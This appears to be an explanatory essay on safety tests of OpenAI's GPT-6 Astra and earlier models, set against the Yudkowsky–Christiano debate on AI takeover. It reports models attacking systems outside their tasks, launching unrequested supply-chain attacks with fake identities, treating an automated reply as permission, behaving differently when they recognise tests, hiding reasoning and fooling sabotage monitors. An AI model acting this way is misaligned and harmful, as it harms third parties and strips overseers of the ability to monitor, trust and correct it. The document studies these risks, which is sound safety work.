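The first test is based on the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI took the hardest problems from the hacking benchmark its agents had been working on in July and hid a second copy of each answer in the software around the test. A model could get that copy only by attacking a system outside its task. Sol did so more than half the time. Astra never did, even though it solved the assigned problem in only 1.3% of runs. OpenAI says it did not design training exercises to match this test, though its training did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks.

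For the coding test, OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to coding agents. It removed the last step of each conversation and had both models complete that step with simulated tools. A monitoring model then looked for misbehaviour. It counted behaviour as serious, for example deleting stored data without asking, if a reasonable user would not have expected it and would strongly object. Sol had 73 serious cases and Astra had 34. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference, but with so few cases, the true fall could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 70%.

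Some of the improvement is smaller for customers than for researchers, because simple instructions already prevented much of what the new training prevents. In the office tests, OpenAI normally tells the model when to stop and ask for approval. Without those instructions, Sol caused an unintended outcome 18.8% of the time and Astra 3.4%. With them, the rates were 8.0% and 3.0%.

Astra also did worse on one kind of behaviour in the coding test, searching for passwords and access keys more often than Sol.

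### An attack that became more common

AISI tested Astra before its release and found a problem that OpenAI's planted targets had not revealed. It gave the model a difficult hacking exercise in which earlier attempts had failed and somebody had apparently left internet access on by accident. Other language models simulated the internet by generating responses to everything Astra did. AISI wanted to see whether the model would leave the exercise and carry out a supply-chain attack, planting harmful code in software that other people install.

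According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed a supply chain attack that nobody had asked for in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 never did. In the simulation, Astra invented identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to argue against correct security reviews. AISI had switched off the classifiers OpenAI uses to block such activity, so the figures show how the model behaves without its outer safeguards.

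Oddly, Astra never attacked OpenAI's planted targets but attacked outsiders in more than a quarter of AISI's runs. Its training may have taught it to avoid the kind of cheating that happened in July without teaching it to respect limits in general. Skill is another possible reason, because a supply-chain attack takes many steps and a weaker model might fail to finish one it was equally likely to start. Astra may also have recognised that the internet was fake and treated attacks on it as harmless.

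Clearer instructions prevented most attacks, but developers can't write a rule for every opportunity an agent might find. In results that OpenAI published in the system card, Astra misbehaved in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when AISI prohibited it more clearly. The 12% differs from the 29.2% figure presumably because it comes from a different version of the test.

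Astra often requested permission before attacking, which Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. An automatic reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval even after writing in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. Requesting permission is more polite and perhaps more cautious, but it did not stop the attacks.

AISI found no such problem in a separate test of whether Astra would sabotage safety research inside a simulated AI company. It also found no clear upward trend in cheating on its hacking tests. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports cheating rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. AISI saw no clear link between cheating and capability, and thinks the rate depends heavily on how each company trains its models.

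### After GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's next two models did not continue the improvement, so a new model is not reliably safer than the last. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in late September because the model was not good enough at staying within its authorised task or at telling users what it had done. OpenAI did act on what its testing found, but the episode also shows that a developer can do worse on a problem it has just spent two months trying to fix.

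GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. OpenAI's summary of its tests, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, describes the model as similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports to users. Resistance to jailbreaks got worse, and OpenAI responded by changing which high-risk requests the model refuses. Thezvi argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because tests become more misleading and the challenge grows as models improve. The point about the growing challenge matches the adjustment for difficulty in the learning-curve calculation, where risk can rise even though developers keep learning.

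Anthropic's estimate of the risk from misaligned behaviour in its own models moved in the same direction, rising from "very low" to "low" between two of its system cards. A developer could reasonably raise its estimate even if the later model behaves no worse, because that model can do more damage or because staff are less sure that their tests would catch a problem. The labels are Anthropic's own and have no numbers attached, so nobody can calculate how much the estimated risk rose.

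### When the model knows it is in a test

*Evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can make a falling failure rate misleading. Suppose two versions of a model each misbehave 5% of the time when they think their work is real and never when they recognise a test. If the older version recognises 20% of tests, its measured rate is 4%. If the newer version recognises 80%, its measured rate is 1%. The measured rate would fall by three quarters, but customers would see misbehaviour just as often as before.

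Astra recognises tests, or at least mentions them, more often than earlier models did. In OpenAI's simulated coding work, Astra mentioned a possible test in its reasoning in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for Sol. Apollo found such remarks in 41.1% of its samples from Astra and 27.7% from GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning setting, and in just over half at Astra's highest setting. Because of these remarks, and because it had only three days for testing, Apollo doesn't regard Astra's low rates of misbehaviour, including the fall from 36% to 0.17% in falsified data, as substantial evidence that the model is well aligned.

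OpenAI tried to correct for this in its coding test by removing every case where either model mentioned a test. Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This is useful evidence against the simplest version of the worry, but a model can notice a test without mentioning it.

Making the test more realistic helps too. OpenAI showed a judge model pairs of transcripts, one from real work and one from the simulation, and asked which was real. The judge picked the simulated one 42.6% of the time. Random guessing would give 50%, so the simulation was fairly convincing, at least to that judge.

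Evaluation awareness can also make a model look worse than it is. A model that thinks a network is imaginary might attack it because it believes no one will be harmed, like a player shooting people in a video game. If Astra attacked only when it correctly recognised AISI's simulation, the 29.2% would be much weaker evidence of what it would do on real networks. AISI considers this the main limitation of its result.

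But models can mistake real systems for simulated ones, so a model that behaves badly whenever it believes nothing is real can still be dangerous. In Anthropic's break-ins, Claude mostly assumed that the real systems were part of the exercise. AISI reported a similar incident in 2026, in which agents in one of its routine hacking tests acted against real people and organisations. It later investigated why Claude Mythos 5 had pursued an unauthorised supply-chain attack during that incident.

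### Reasoning that is harder to monitor

Developers could partly compensate for evaluation awareness by reading a model's chain of thought, since a model that behaves well only because it suspects a test may write down that suspicion. This check became less reliable with Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as better aligned than Sol but less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning.

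Part of the change is that Astra writes less. OpenAI gave a monitoring model only the written reasoning and asked it questions about what Astra had done, such as whether a hint had influenced Astra's answer. The monitor did worse than it had with Sol, mostly because Astra's reasoning was shorter and sometimes empty. When Astra wrote more, most of the difference disappeared, but in a few tests the reasons it gave still left out what had influenced it.

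Astra also has more control over what it writes in its reasoning. OpenAI tests this by giving a model a problem and an odd rule for its reasoning, such as alternating capital and small letters. In reasoning of about 750 to 1,250 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), Astra followed the rule 60.9% of the time, Sol 16.1% and GPT-5.5 1.7%. When OpenAI gave Astra a history question and told it to think about anything else, it described sunlight on a wooden desk and then answered correctly.

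A model that can do this on request could, in principle, do it to hide a plan. OpenAI tested this more directly by asking Astra to complete a normal coding task while secretly sabotaging the company's systems, for example by turning off monitoring. OpenAI then deleted that request from the record and had monitors look for the sabotage. Astra was much better than Sol at fooling monitors that saw only its reasoning. It almost never fooled a very sensitive monitor that saw everything, but OpenAI's everyday monitoring system sometimes didn't rate the sabotage as urgent enough to alert the security team.

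OpenAI found no sign that Astra can conceal complicated reasoning inside innocent-looking text, so it would probably struggle to hide a plan that it has to work out in writing. But it needs to write out less than before, and AISI's results suggest that the tasks it can do without written reasoning may be about ten times as long.

OpenAI is fairly confident that it did not reward or penalise Astra's chain of thought to any significant degree, yet the model's control over its reasoning grew during training, and the cause is still unclear. Another developer that takes the same precaution could therefore still end up with a model whose reasoning it can't read.

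Reduced monitorability also means that some of the fall in serious cases, from 73 for Sol to 34 for Astra, could be a fall in detection. In the simulated coding work, OpenAI relied on the models' written reasoning to identify misbehaviour. If its monitor had caught 90% of Sol's serious cases but only 42% of Astra's, both models would have had about 81. The actual difference in detection rates is probably smaller, since the monitor also saw what the models did.

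The tests that depend on actions are stronger evidence, because a monitor can see whether a model attacked a planted target or made an unauthorised purchase without knowing the model's reasoning. OpenAI found that monitors which saw only actions did better with Astra than with Sol, although in one test this was because Astra was worse at hiding stolen information.

OpenAI released Astra partly because its alignment tests showed that Astra respects restrictions better than Sol. It also said that it will not accept further losses in monitoring beyond some limit, which it has not specified, without new ways to show that good behaviour carries over to new situations. According to the summary that thezvi quotes, the later GPT-6.2 Astra evaded this kind of monitoring better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests and showed more signs of evaluation awareness.

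### How harm can grow while the failure rate falls

Expected harm is roughly the number of tasks, times the share that fail, times the average harm per failure. A safer model lowers only the share that fail, and it may raise the other two numbers.

If the rates of serious flags in OpenAI's coding test held in everyday use, a million tasks with Sol would produce about 1,350 serious cases. If people trusted Astra more and gave it three million tasks, it would produce about 1,900, even though each task is less than half as likely to go wrong. Astra would produce more serious cases than Sol if people used it more than about 2.1 times as much. OpenAI now uses software tools to monitor all of Astra's work, including for outside customers. This could prevent some of the harm, but it also gives the monitors more to catch.

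Each failure can also do more damage as models become more capable. AISI built a small simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol never took over the network, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra did so in every run they completed, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). A typical success took GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours and cost $429, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

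The National Cyber Security Centre, a British government body that helped review the network's design, warns against treating this as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a set-up mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Still, an unauthorised attack by Astra could plausibly reach systems that one by Sol could not. If the average failure does three times as much harm but happens half as often, the expected harm per task rises by 50%.

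### Yudkowsky's case that the methods will break

Every test so far has involved models that people could switch off. Researchers have long disagreed about whether methods that work on such models would also work on one able to overpower its developer. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the best-known argument that they won't.

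Developers can safely train and test a system only while its failures are survivable. They then have to hope that the good behaviour carries over to a system whose failures are not. Yudkowsky argues that the crucial difference is whether the system could win if it turned on its developer. A weak system would lose, so if it understands this, it has a reason to behave well whatever its goals are. When a system first has a real chance of winning, nobody will be able to correct it any longer.

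Developers could try to create a small version of that temptation in a weaker system and train it to resist. Yudkowsky expects this to produce a fix that works on the small version but fails in a much more intelligent system. He also thinks capabilities could grow quickly enough to break several safeguards at once. His main analogy is evolution, which selected people for having descendants, and this worked well enough until they became clever enough to invent contraception.

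If Yudkowsky is right, developers could share every lesson promptly and still fail, because they would learn little about the first dangerous attempt from a hundred safe ones with weaker systems.

### Christiano's reply

Paul Christiano, who helped invent RLHF, answered later the same month in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agrees that powerful systems could permanently take control from people, and that developers have to get alignment right the first time it becomes critical. But he thinks Yudkowsky wrongly treats the second point as meaning that developers can't learn much from earlier experiments.

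Researchers can study similar problems in weaker systems, for instance by building models that deceive people and testing which methods detect or prevent the deception. Christiano also expects AI systems to become useful for alignment research before they can overpower anyone. He considers evolution a poor analogy because nobody was steering it, and animal breeding a closer one because breeders can watch for the traits they want and adjust. He thinks that if careful people had bred humans for friendliness over many generations, the friendliness would probably have lasted even as human abilities grew well beyond today's.

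Christiano concedes that early failures won't force anyone to solve the problem. A company can sell a model whose motives nobody understands, even though it couldn't sell a bridge that falls down. He thinks this makes the problem much harder for institutions than for scientists. On his view, learning from each other could work, provided developers choose to act on what they learn.

### How the test results bear on the dispute

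Christiano is right that smaller versions of the worrying behaviour appear early. Current models cheat, exceed their authority, act differently when they notice a test and, when asked, hide what they are doing. Researchers can also study these problems quickly. OpenAI turned the July attack into a test within two months, and its next model passed. AISI based its supply-chain test on earlier incidents and found the problem in a simulation before customers had the model.

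AISI's comparison of cheating rates also gives some support to Christiano's argument. If cheating depends more on how a company trains a model than on how capable the model is, developers have some control over it, as breeders do.

Yudkowsky's prediction that fixes will be narrow also has some support. Astra avoided the planted targets that resembled the July attack but carried out a different kind of attack that its predecessors rarely or never completed. AISI similarly concluded from its test that past incidents were valuable for working out what to test, but that finding failures no earlier model has shown is an urgent and unsolved problem.

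The supply-chain attacks don't look much like the rebellion Yudkowsky describes, though. Astra asked for permission and mostly stopped when the instructions were clear. This suggests that it pursued its task too hard and interpreted its permissions too broadly, not that it was waiting for a chance to rebel successfully. But a system that was only pretending to be obedient would probably also follow clear instructions in a test, so the result doesn't rule out pretense.

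The loss of monitorability supports both Yudkowsky and Christiano. Reading a model's reasoning was one of the few ways to tell whether it had good motives or was only acting as if it did, and this method became noticeably less reliable in a single generation. Yudkowsky warns about this kind of breakdown. But OpenAI measured the change and published it while the model was still controllable, as Christiano would hope. If the method had failed without anyone noticing, that would have been stronger evidence against his view.

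Results on AISI's network test jumped from no successes to success on every attempt, which shows how suddenly a new option can become available, even if the underlying skill improves gradually. Suppose an attack needs 20 steps in a row to succeed. A model that succeeds at each step 70% of the time completes the attack about once in 1,250 tries, while one that succeeds at each step 99% of the time completes it in 82% of tries. A developer that tracks only completed attacks would get almost no warning, but also measuring the separate steps would give it much more, so part of this danger depends on what developers choose to measure.

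The other results have little bearing on the dispute. The time it takes to find a jailbreak and resistance to hidden instructions both measure how well a model withstands human attackers, while Yudkowsky's argument is about what the system itself does. The drop in flags for careless coding is welcome, but a model can become more careful with people's files without becoming more trustworthy when it has a chance to take control. No published test has given a model a real chance to overpower its developer, and nobody could run such a test safely.

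Developers could still collect better evidence before that point. They could use the same alignment method on several generations of models while outsiders test each one for failures that the developer has never seen or trained against. It would support Christiano's view if later models also passed these unfamiliar tests more often. It would support Yudkowsky's view if each model passed the tests based on the last model's failures and then failed in some new way. GPT-6 Astra fits the second pattern, but it is only one model, and its training changed along with its capability.
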